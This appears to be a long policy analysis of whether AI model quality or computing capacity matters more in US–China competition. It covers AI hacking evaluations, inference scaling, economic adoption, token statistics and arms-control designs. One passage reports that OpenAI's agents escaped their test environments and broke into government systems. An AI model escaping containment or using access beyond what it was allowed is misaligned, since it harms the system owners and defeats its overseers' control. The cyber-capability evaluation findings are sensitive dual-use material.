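| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A country with only GPT-5.6 Sol might never have succeeded, however many copies it ran. But a short series of failures can't prove that, because a model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time will still fail ten times in a row about one time in 20.

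The results are also weak evidence about attacks on real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main reasons: AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The comparison between the models is more informative than the success rates, provided all three had the same head start.

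On real software and hardware, the advantage of a better model is smaller. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports testing GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a set of such targets with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that the older model missed, some in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges went unsolved, as did all of those in the top category.

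### Could weaker models have found the same flaws?

Three companies tested whether other models could match the findings Anthropic credited to Mythos. All three sell security products, so they have an interest in the answer.

AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company showed eight models the stretch of code that contained a flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. All eight spotted the flaw, including a model with only 3.6 billion active parameters that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a similar system.

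Critics objected that AISLE had done the hard part itself. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models knew which code to look at and got hints about what was wrong with it. Only one of them found the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE's author replied in the comments that the company's full system had matched and sometimes beaten Mythos at finding zero-days in real software. That may be true, but it is evidence for the whole system, not for small models working alone.

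False alarms are a bigger problem. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* quotes a reader's count of AISLE's results, in which the models flagged flawed code in 18 of 18 tests but also flagged sound code in 12 of 18. At those rates, a model checking 10,000 pieces of code, ten of them seriously flawed, would flag all ten along with about 6,660 sound pieces, so only about one warning in 667 would be real. Running nine times as many copies would produce nine times as many warnings to check.

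Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a harder test, in which five models each had eight attempts to find the OpenBSD flaw in a whole file. None gave a completely correct answer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, naming the right function every time but ranking it first only once. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were also tested, so the best public models of the time failed as well as the cheap ones.

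Vidoc Security also tried GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on Mythos's published findings. It concluded in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) that the main building blocks were already available to everyone and that the hard part was making them work reliably.

Anthropic also relied on repeated attempts, running Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the worst flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. A country needs a model good enough to have some chance of success on each run, and enough runs to make success likely.

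A weaker model's difficulty in finding flaws matters less once someone else has found them. A published fix shows roughly where the flaw was, much as AISLE's test did. Mantell and Stewart report that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using fixes that had not yet reached users. A country that uses its better model for defence may therefore lose part of its monopoly with each fix, unless the fixes reach users quickly.

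### How much do extra tokens buy?

Hacking suits repeated attempts, because an agent can usually tell whether it has broken in. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rates followed the usual pattern, rising by about the same number of points with each doubling of the budget. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost around $10.

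AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. If success rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens, nine times as many tokens would add about 17 percentage points.

AISI also measures a model's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert would take. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon of the best models from about two hours to 14, and that of one other recent model from 40 minutes to four hours. Twenty times the tokens lengthened the horizon six- or sevenfold, which implies that nine times the tokens would lengthen it about fourfold.

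AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, so the fourfold gain from nine times the tokens would equal about nine months of progress. The trend for the past year's models was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, and at that pace the gain would equal only six months. Either figure would roughly cover the lag between the best open-weight and closed models in cyber, but only by using the whole ninefold lead in computing.

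The estimate is probably too favourable to the side with the weaker model, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. The difference is large on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

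Cheaper models are far more cost-effective on easier tasks. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, so the same money buys 45 times as many successes from DeepSeek, the weaker model.

Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who argues that if more tokens keep revealing more flaws, defenders would have to use more tokens looking for flaws in a system than attackers do. If Breunig is right, security depends on the size of a country's computing budget, and the United States has a large advantage.

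Attackers, though, are rarely short of computing power. Ten thousand attacks at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 each would cost $1.7 million, or 840,000 chip-hours at $2 per chip-hour. China's stock of roughly 4.2 million H100-equivalents could supply that in 12 minutes, but China lacks a model that good. Defenders need far more computing power because they have to check all the software they depend on, so the number of AI instances they can run probably matters more to them than to attackers.

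### Nine AI workers for every one of China's

Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the American lead in computing would give the United States about nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy or the armed forces. Parrack thinks that is enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still have more workers everywhere else.

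He calls nine to one something of a floor, and suggests that the ratio could reach about 17 to one. To rebuild that figure, let China's computing be 1 unit and America's 9. China spends half a unit on research and has half a unit left to run AI workers. One American laboratory matches China's research with half a unit, which leaves 8.5:

8.5 ÷ 0.5 = 17

Parrack writes that each American laboratory could match China's research, but the figure of 17 holds only if one does. If four laboratories each spent half a unit, 7 units would remain, and the ratio would be 14 to one. It also depends on the size of the overall lead:

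| American lead in computing | One laboratory matches China's research | Four laboratories match it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 9 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 7 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

These ratios assume that American laboratories cut their research to the level needed to match China. They now spend much more than that, so the ratio of AI workers would rise above nine to one only if they cut back. Parrack also says that matching China would take a small fraction of a laboratory's computing, but if the United States has 30 million H100-equivalents, China's half unit is about 1.7 million, or 30 to 50 per cent of what an average top-five American developer has.

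Comparing the total numbers of attackers and defenders can mislead, because attackers choose where to concentrate. Suppose the United States spreads 9 million AI defenders evenly over 100,000 important networks, or 90 per network. If China sends 1 million AI attackers against 1,000 of those networks, each faces 1,000 attackers, who outnumber its defenders about 11 to 1. But the defenders can move copies to a network within minutes of noticing an attack, and a flaw that one of them finds in widely used software can be fixed for everyone.

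### Lanchester's laws

The best-known attempt to weigh numbers against quality in battle is a pair of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War. Both describe how fast two sides destroy each other, and they measure quality by how quickly one unit knocks out enemy units.

Lanchester's linear law fits fighting in which only a few units can engage at once, such as swordsmen in a narrow pass. A side's strength is its quality multiplied by its numbers. His square law fits aimed fire, where every unit can shoot at any enemy. Numbers then help in two ways, because the larger side has more guns and the smaller side has to spread its fire over more targets:

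linear law: strength = quality × numbers

square law: strength = quality × numbers²

A side outnumbered nine to one therefore needs nine times the quality to fight to a draw under the linear law and 81 times under the square law. If 100 units fight 900 to the end, the results are:

| Quality of the smaller side's units | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Larger side wins with 800 left | Larger side wins with 894 left |
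| 9 times | Draw | Larger side wins with 849 left |
| 81 times | Smaller side wins with 89 left | Draw |

Nobody has measured the quality of an AI agent in Lanchester's sense. If it doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI's time horizons do, a country outnumbered nine to one would need models 15 months ahead under the linear law and 30 months ahead under the square law. Even 15 months is longer than any current estimate of the American lead, and China, which has the smaller stock of chips, also has the weaker models. On this very rough calculation, numbers would matter more than quality in a war between AI-controlled forces.

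The laws assume that each side starts with a fixed force of identical units, that losses are permanent, and that each unit fights at a constant rate. The square law also assumes that every unit can find and reach the enemy. J. H. Engel showed in 1954 that the square law fitted American losses in the battle of Iwo Jima, but tests on other battles have given mixed results.

Several of these assumptions fail for AI agents. An operator can restart a deleted instance in seconds, so a country's permanent losses are chips, power stations and equipment. Hacking agents mostly attack software rather than each other, and one good attack can work against thousands of machines. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and a trick that fools one will probably fool them all, so a thousand copies may be worth much less than a thousand independent soldiers.

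The most important limit in a physical war is equipment. An agent can't fire a missile that nobody has built or hit a target that no sensor has found. Suppose one country has 9 million agents and 50,000 drones, while its rival has 1 million agents and 100,000 drones, and each drone needs one agent. The rival can fly twice as many drones despite having 8 million fewer agents. China makes most of the world's small drones, so equipment may favour China even though it has fewer chips.

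Forces at the front may not be able to use data-centre capacity. A drone that loses its radio link has to rely on whatever model fits on its own chip, and that model will be much smaller than the country's best. The number of instances should matter more behind the lines, in work such as sorting satellite images, translating intercepted messages and planning supplies.

### How much military evidence is there?

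AI agents have already broken into live government systems without anyone telling them to. Parrack describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. Because these break-ins were unplanned, they don't show what a state could do on purpose.

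The case that a lead in AI would decide a war is mostly theoretical. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) responds to the argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in the best model would become military domination, and why people who expect this treat factories, energy, logistics and allies as secondary. The same objection applies to Parrack's ninefold advantage in workers, because it counts how many workers the chips could run and doesn't measure what they would achieve in a war.

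Governments are acting without waiting for better evidence. In January 2026, the US defence secretary ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) criticises the order for assuming there is an AI arms race, although nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is ahead and the available numbers come from companies that profit from them. The order also requires the military to design systems whose parts it can replace as fast as the commercial market moves. That would let it adopt better models quickly, which is sensible if quality matters, but it doesn't settle how many instances a force needs.

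No published exercise seems to have pitted a few instances of a better model against many instances of a weaker one, with both sides using the same equipment. If the Pentagon has run such a test, the results are probably secret, since the January order has a classified annex.

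## Does computing capacity or adoption limit the economic gain?

A country with more chips can run more AI instances, but its economy gains only if businesses can use them. As long as people still have to do half of a typical job, even ten times as many instances add little to what each worker produces. Computing capacity probably already limits adoption in China, because China has far fewer chips per worker than the United States.

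### Heim's argument, step by step

The best-known economic case for counting instances is Lennart Heim's argument about virtual employees, made for RAND in spring 2025. He argued that if AI systems can do the mental work of remote colleagues, a country with about ten times as much computing power can employ about ten times as many of them in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research, and the gains compound over time. The advantage would hold even if Chinese models were just as good.

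Heim expected China to match American models in 2025. China was still at least three months behind in late 2026, so the United States now has both better models and the capacity to run more AI instances.

The comparison with employees is loose because a remote colleague takes over a whole job, while the digital workers in Epoch AI's estimate could do only some of a job's tasks. The link between chips and the number of AI workers is sounder, although that number also depends on the model and the length of the requests. The tenfold lead was a round figure. Heim's own chart gave the United States 77 per cent of computing capacity and China 12 per cent, a little over six to one, and estimates for late 2026 range from six to one to eleven to one.

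The weakest step is the last one, from more AI workers to a larger economic gain, because it assumes that the extra workers have something useful to do. If American companies already had all the AI labour they could use, more chips would add nothing. Heim himself wrote that the true measure might be how well a country deploys and integrates AI at scale.

### Is computing scarce?

Suppliers in both the United States and China report more demand than they can meet. In July, Google's chief executive said the company was still short of capacity (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Outside developers' use of its models had risen from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter, and its backlog of cloud orders had reached $514 billion. *中国日均词元调用量突破500万亿，国产大模型稳居全球第一梯队* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Chinese internet companies are signing long-term contracts to secure data-centre capacity.

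Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) gives an official utilisation rate of 71.4 per cent for China's computing facilities. That suggests some spare capacity, but the figure covers facilities nationwide, and operators need to keep some machines free for busy hours.

A shortage shows that customers want more computing at today's prices, but the extra use may not be worth much to them. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes how the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending while its developers' token use kept growing, partly by making cheaper Chinese models the default for engineers. A company that can do this was probably paying for better models than much of its work needed.

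Dividing the rough instance counts given earlier by the number of workers, about 160 million in the United States and more than 700 million in China, shows how different the two countries' positions are:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | American workers per instance | Chinese workers per instance |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (short chats) | 0.6 | 18–28 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 58–88 |
| 128,000 (long agent tasks) | 23 | 700–1,200 |

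American chips could run more than one chat all day for every American worker, so a chip shortage doesn't stop an American accountant from using a chatbot. Agents that work for hours on large projects are scarce in both the United States and China. The American figures overstate domestic capacity because many of those chips serve foreign customers, but even after correcting for that, China would have much less computing per worker.

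### What a bottleneck does to the gain

Suppose an insurance clerk spends half of an eight-hour day reading documents and drafting letters, and the other half phoning customers and visiting damaged houses. AI makes the reading and drafting ten times as fast, so four hours become 24 minutes. The day's work now takes 4.4 hours, which makes the clerk 1.8 times as fast. If AI made the paperwork 100 times as fast, the clerk would be 1.98 times as fast. As long as the calls and visits take four hours, AI can't more than double the clerk's speed. Teams of agents are limited in the same way by the steps that have to happen in order.

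The value of extra instances depends heavily on how much of the job AI can do:

| Share of the job AI speeds up | Whole job if that share is 10 times as fast | Whole job if it is 100 times as fast | Gain from the extra speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 times | 1.25 times | 2% |
| 50% | 1.82 times | 1.98 times | 9% |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 35% |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 144% |

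If AI can do half of a job, and each worker already has enough AI to do that half ten times as fast, a tenfold lead in instances raises the worker's output by at most another 9 per cent. A better model that could do 80 per cent of the job at the same speed would double the worker's output, from 1.8 to 3.6 times the original. A lead in instances becomes valuable when AI can do nearly all of the job, or when many workers still have no AI and the extra instances can go to them.

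Xinhua reports that automatic visual inspection in Chinese factories is more than six times as efficient as human inspection. If inspection takes 5 per cent of a factory's labour, that raises output per worker by about 4 per cent. Xinhua also reports that AI has cut the time spent on preclinical drug research, the work before human trials, by 40 per cent. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and four of them are preclinical, patients get it 1.6 years, or 13 per cent, sooner. More instances would do little to shorten the human trials.

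Companies can move a bottleneck by reorganising the work. The insurer could let customers photograph the damage themselves, so that AI could handle most claims from start to finish. Such changes take time, data and staff who understand the new system. *从1000亿到500万亿* (李, 2026) reports a speech by Liao Xiangke, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Liao thinks success in using AI for science will now depend less on computing power or algorithms than on who first gathers good data and expert knowledge.

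### The case that spread decides

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest historical case for adoption in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, which improve work in many industries but take decades to spread. In his view, the country that spreads them most widely pulls ahead, even if another country leads in inventing them or in one prominent industry. The usual account is that a country rises by dominating the newest industry.

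In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. Ding credits the American supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, which was large. A century later, Japan led in several branches of electronics but never overtook the United States, which used computers more widely.

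Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and AI differs from earlier technologies. One factory's use of interchangeable parts didn't limit other factories' use of the method, but each AI instance occupies scarce chips while it runs, so a chip shortage can directly slow the spread of AI.

Graylin makes a similar argument about the present in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. He argues that when good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage goes to the country that uses them most effectively across its economy. He points out that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users and that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations.

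His best example is an American failure. Military planners reportedly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model then 20 months old, for operations against Iran, partly because security approval can take more than a year. If so, the model's age was more than twice the highest current estimate of the American lead in models.

Graylin's figures don't show that China uses AI more than the United States. Google's Gemini app has 950 million monthly users worldwide, and nearly 90 of the 100 largest American companies use its business version. Many industrial robots follow fixed programs and don't need a language model. Ding also emphasizes adoption, but has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that forecasts of its rise therefore overstate its power.

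The Chinese government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent of the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by the end of the decade. Goujon and colleagues call these targets vague and difficult to quantify. Xinhua puts AI adoption among manufacturers with sales above 20 million yuan (about $3 million) at just over 30 per cent, but a factory can count as an adopter if it has a single AI inspection camera.

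Kyle Chan told Congress, in testimony published by Brookings, that Chinese policymakers are more interested in efficient models, wide adoption and robots than in building a human-level AI. He attributes this partly to their shortage of computing and capital. But wide adoption also requires computing capacity. Goujon and colleagues expect AI agents to need a massive expansion of Chinese data centres, because phones and factory machines can't run long, complicated tasks on their own. American chip controls could therefore hold back adoption as well as research.

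### Can token use measure adoption?

Token use measures how much AI people actually run, while a count of instances measures how much they could run. China publishes an official national total. The United States has no comparable one, so the nearest figures come from companies:

| Count | Date | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| China, official | Early 2024 | 0.1 trillion |
| China, official | Start of 2025 | Just over 1 trillion |
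| China, official | End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| China, official | March 2026 | 140 trillion |
| China, official | June 2026 | 500 trillion |
| Google, all products | Autumn 2025 | 43 trillion |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | About 105 trillion |
| Google, outside developers only | July 2026 | 32 trillion |

The early 2025 figure comes from the Fujian provincial government (2026). The Google totals are monthly figures from The Decoder and PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, converted to daily use.

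By these figures, Google alone processed three quarters as many tokens in May as China did in March, but only about a fifth as many as China did in June. China's total grew more than 3.5-fold between March and June, which is suspicious because it had grown by only 40 per cent between December and March, according to Zhu in *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*. Agents may have caused some of the later growth, but a broader definition may have too, since Huxiu found that definitions alone can change a company's total almost fourfold.

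Token counts are also hard to compare between languages and developers. Each developer has its own tokeniser, a program that cuts text into tokens. If one tokeniser turns a 100-character Chinese message into 60 tokens and another turns it into 120, the same message adds twice as many tokens to the second company's total. An English translation would give a third count.

Token use varies even more between models. If one model answers a question in 500 tokens and another writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning first, the second uses about 20 times as many tokens for the same answer. Weaker models tend to need more tokens, so a country could lead in token use because its models are worse. The Decoder concluded that Google's token total mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of practical value.

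The most quoted comparison uses data from the marketplace OpenRouter. Yang's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* relies on its data from March. EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) reports 165.94 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 13.94 trillion for American models in the last full week of November, China's 31st weekly lead in a row. That streak matches OpenRouter's record, since Xinhua counted 13 consecutive weekly leads there up to 26 July, 18 weeks earlier.

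The American figure is about 2 trillion tokens a day, roughly 2 per cent of what Google was processing in May. The Chinese total rose by 49 per cent that week while the American total fell by 27 per cent. Neither country's economy changed that much in a week, so the swing probably came from developers switching between models.

### Indices that combine the measures

Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, propose a single national figure modelled on GDP. The Stanford proposal defines it as:

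gross domestic intelligence = intelligence per watt × the smaller of (power available for AI, power the chips could use)

Intelligence per watt is the amount of useful model output a country gets for each unit of power. A country's score is its intelligence per watt multiplied by the power its chips can actually use. Suppose the United States has enough chips to use 40 gigawatts but only 30 gigawatts to run them, while China has enough chips to use 10 gigawatts and 100 gigawatts of spare power. If Chinese chips produce 40 per cent as much per watt, the United States scores 30 × 1 = 30 and China scores 10 × 0.4 = 4. More power would not raise China's score, and more chips would not raise the American one. Dunnmon and colleagues think the real situation is roughly like this, with China short of chips and the United States short of grid connections. But chip factories are also running close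 to capacity, and if chips limit the United States too, more grid connections alone would not raise its score.

They argue that the United States could raise its score two- to fourfold by running easy questions on laptops and phones. In their tests, small models that fit on such devices answered 88.7 per cent of everyday single questions correctly. Sending each question to the smallest model that could handle it cut energy use by 64 per cent, which allows 2.8 times as many answers for the same energy. They estimate that personal devices would also add 30 to 40 per cent to national inference capacity. Multiplied together, the two gains come to 3.6 to 3.9 times, near the top of their range. The estimate covers single questions, but much of the new demand comes from agents whose long histories would not fit in a phone's memory.

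The index also hides model quality. Suppose a small model answers 88.7 per cent of questions correctly on a tenth of the power that a frontier model needs to answer all of them. Its intelligence per watt is almost nine times as high. A country that ran only small models would get the better score but could not answer the hardest 11 per cent of questions, which might include the most important ones in research or cyber defence. The index also leaves out adoption, because its formula counts the power a country could use for AI, whether or not anyone needs the answers.

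Rhodium's report of August 2026 takes the opposite approach and scores eight layers of technology separately, from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). Most scores come from shares of world supply, so an 85 per cent share scores 3.4. The "other allies" column covers the rest of the G7 and the EU, along with South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel:

| Layer | United States | Other allies | China |
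|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Communications networks | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Goujon and colleagues don't average the layers, since which side leads would depend on the layers and allies included. Across all eight layers, China averages 1.7 and the United States 1.3. Across semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and models, the three layers that dominate debate in Washington, the United States averages 2.1 and China 1.4. When American allies are included, the US side also leads across all eight layers, with an average of 2.2.

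Even a single layer's score can combine opposite results. China's slight lead in models comes from averaging test scores with downloads of open-weight models. Every model that advanced the frontier on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, while Chinese models had 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025 and American ones 31 per cent. The American semiconductor score is low because it covers equipment, materials and manufacturing but not chip design, in which American companies lead.

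An average also lets strength in one layer offset weakness in another, even when one can't replace the other. China produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, which goes into the optical fibre that data centres need in large quantities, and an American lead in cloud computing can't replace it. Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, equivalent to about 110 gigawatts after allowing for its less efficient chips. That would still match American computing power, but only if China can get the chips.

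## What would an arms-control agreement limit under each measure?

If model quality decides the contest between the United States and China, an agreement should limit how good models can become. It could cap training runs or research computing, or restrict the release of models that test above a set level of ability. If capacity decides the contest, an agreement should limit chips, data centres or the electricity they use. A freeze on quality would leave the American lead in chips in place. China would have good reason to refuse a freeze on chips, because it would lock in that lead. Both kinds of agreement would also have to account for the fact that the same chips can serve customers or train new models.

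### Who gains from each design

| What the agreement limits | What stays free | Who gains from a freeze at today's levels |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Number of instances, better training methods | China catches up in quality, but the United States keeps its lead in chips |
| Research computing, with equal caps | Serving customers | China, because its research would no longer be slower |
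| Release of models above a tested ability | Use inside companies and governments | Countries whose developers can keep their best models private |
| Number of chips | Better models, more efficient software | United States |
| Electricity for data centres | More efficient chips | United States |

If both countries agreed now to train nothing better than Claude Fable 5.2, Chinese developers would probably reach that limit during 2027, since they are three to nine months behind. The United States would then lose its lead in quality, but it could still run about seven times as many instances as China.

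Stopping training and research would also free the chips now used for that work to run models. By the rough count given earlier, in which 40 per cent of chips run models, the United States can run 84 million instances of Kimi K2.6 and China 8 to 12 million. If every chip ran models, the totals would be 210 million and 20 to 30 million. The ratio would stay the same, but the American lead would grow from about 75 million instances to about 185 million.

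A quality freeze could therefore suit both governments if the American one measures AI power by capacity and the Chinese one measures it by quality. If their beliefs were reversed, the Americans would think they were giving up their real lead, and the Chinese would think they were getting little in return.

Capping the number of operations in a training run doesn't freeze model quality for long, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation. DeepSeek probably matched OpenAI's o1 with about a tenth of the training computation. An agreement meant to freeze quality also has to limit research, which is much harder to define than a training run.

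A limit on releases would allow a government to keep using a model that the public can't have. It would also be a greater burden on Chinese developers, who publish the weights of many of their best models, than on American ones, who mostly sell access and can withdraw it.

A freeze on chips at the end of 2026 would hold the United States to about 30 million H100-equivalents and China to about 4.2 million. Chinese leaders would find it hard to accept an agreement that gave the United States seven times as much computing power indefinitely, but they might do worse without one. If export controls hold and smuggling stops, the American lead will reach 12 or 15 to one by the end of 2027. China should prefer the freeze unless it expects to make, buy or rent far more chips than outsiders predict. The United States would have to give up growing from 30 million to 75 million H100-equivalents in a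 single year.

An equal ceiling of 10 million H100-equivalents would require the United States to shut down two thirds of its chips, while China could more than double its stock. A five-to-three ratio, with the United States staying at 30 million, would allow China 18 million. But Huawei will make at most about 640,000 H100-equivalents this year, and at that rate China would need more than 20 years to reach its limit. A generous ratio would therefore help China little unless the agreement also allowed it to buy chips.

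A ceiling on electricity would favour the United States, because Chinese chips do only about 40 per cent as much work per watt. If each country could use 30 gigawatts for AI, the United States would have 2.5 times as much computing power as China. Its lead would grow whenever it installed more efficient chips that China couldn't buy.

Negotiators of any limit on capacity also have to decide whose chips to count, because an American company can rent chips in Abu Dhabi as easily as in Texas. A treaty that counted only the chips inside each country's borders would push new data centres abroad.

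### Warships and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the quantity and quality of warships. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. It allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No such ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore of more than 16 inches. A similar AI treaty would set a ratio of chips between countries and cap the ability of any one model.

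Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage but accepted 60 per cent, partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. A country may therefore accept a lower limit in exchange for something else it wants. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later.

The treaty also limited each cruiser, a smaller type of warship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers a navy could have. Navies built many cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons until the 1930 London treaty capped the total for the three largest fleets. An AI agreement that limited only the quality of a country's best model would leave a similar gap, because countries could run any number of copies of a model just below the limit.

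The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, produced the opposite problem because the resulting agreement limited launchers but not warheads. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their long-range missile launchers for five years, at 1,710 for the Americans and about 2,350 for the Soviets. The Americans accepted the lower number partly because they were ahead in fitting one missile with several warheads that could each hit a different target. By the late 1970s, 496 launch tubes on American submarines held missiles with about ten warheads each, so they could hit nearly 5,000 targets instead of 496. The Soviet Union then put up to ten warheads on its own largest missiles.

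Smaller models and better software keep raising the number of AI instances each chip can run, much as a missile launcher can be fitted with more warheads. A country with a frozen stock of chips could therefore still multiply its AI instances every year.

### How quickly could a country break out?

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with uranium. A centrifuge plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, because both require raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. That isotope makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, 3 to 5 per cent of power-station fuel and about 90 per cent of weapons material. Most of the effort comes at the beginning, so a country with a large stock of fuel has already done about two thirds of the work needed for weapons.

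A country's break-out time is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's break-out time from two or three months to about a year, by American estimates. It did so by limiting the number of working centrifuges, the level of enrichment and the amount of enriched uranium Iran could keep.

The equivalent for AI is the time a country would need to train a forbidden model on chips it normally uses for permitted work:

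days = operations in the training run ÷ (H100-equivalents × operations per chip per day)

If training reaches a fifth of an H100's top speed, each chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. The table applies this to three stocks of chips described earlier:

| Chips | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger campus, 81,000 H100-equivalents | 4 days | 36 days | 1 year |
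| Average leading Chinese developer, 325,000 | 1 day | 9 days | 3 months |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, 1.1 million | 6 hours | 3 days | 26 days |

These times are too short for the Chinese developer, whose chips are probably spread over several sites, and they leave out the months of experiments before a big run. Even so, they are short compared with Iran's one-year break-out time. They are shortest for the United States, so Chinese negotiators would have more reason to worry about a sudden American training run than American negotiators would about a Chinese one.

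Switching a data centre from serving customers to training needs new software and some changes to the network, but no new machines. A country could also store partly trained models, much as Iran could have stored enriched uranium, and finish training them later. The same chips could then run the forbidden model. Ord cites Amodei's estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it, so a country that successfully broke out of the agreement would gain a better model and a large AI workforce at almost the same time.

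A treaty could lengthen the break-out time by limiting site size or the speed of the links between chips. Slow links hinder a large training run much more than they hinder chats with customers. But a country could still use chips that only run models to generate training data, as developers already do. A limit on site size would also burden the United States more than China, and it would do little to restrain a country that ran inference across many small sites, which Ord notes is easier than splitting up a large training run.

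### What rules based on training computing miss

Governments already use training computing to pick out models that need extra scrutiny, and Ord lists the main examples. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. President Biden's AI order, since withdrawn, required companies to report models above 10^26, and California's law combines a computing threshold with a company's revenue. A computing threshold has a practical advantage over a test because a developer knows roughly how much computing a run will use before it starts.

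The method works if training computing is a good guide to what a model can do, but inference scaling weakens that link. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European line. By the rule of thumb given earlier, using 100 times as much inference on each task is equivalent to 25 times as much pre-training. On suitable tasks the model would perform like one trained with more than 2 × 10^26 operations, above both the European line and Biden's, though its owner would have broken neither rule. Ord adds that a user can save the extra computing for tasks where it helps, perhaps using 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematical problem as on an easy question.

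A treaty that banned models above a tested ability would have a related problem, because test results depend on how much computing the testers allow. No model finished AISI's simulated 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have passed Mythos Preview as harmless.

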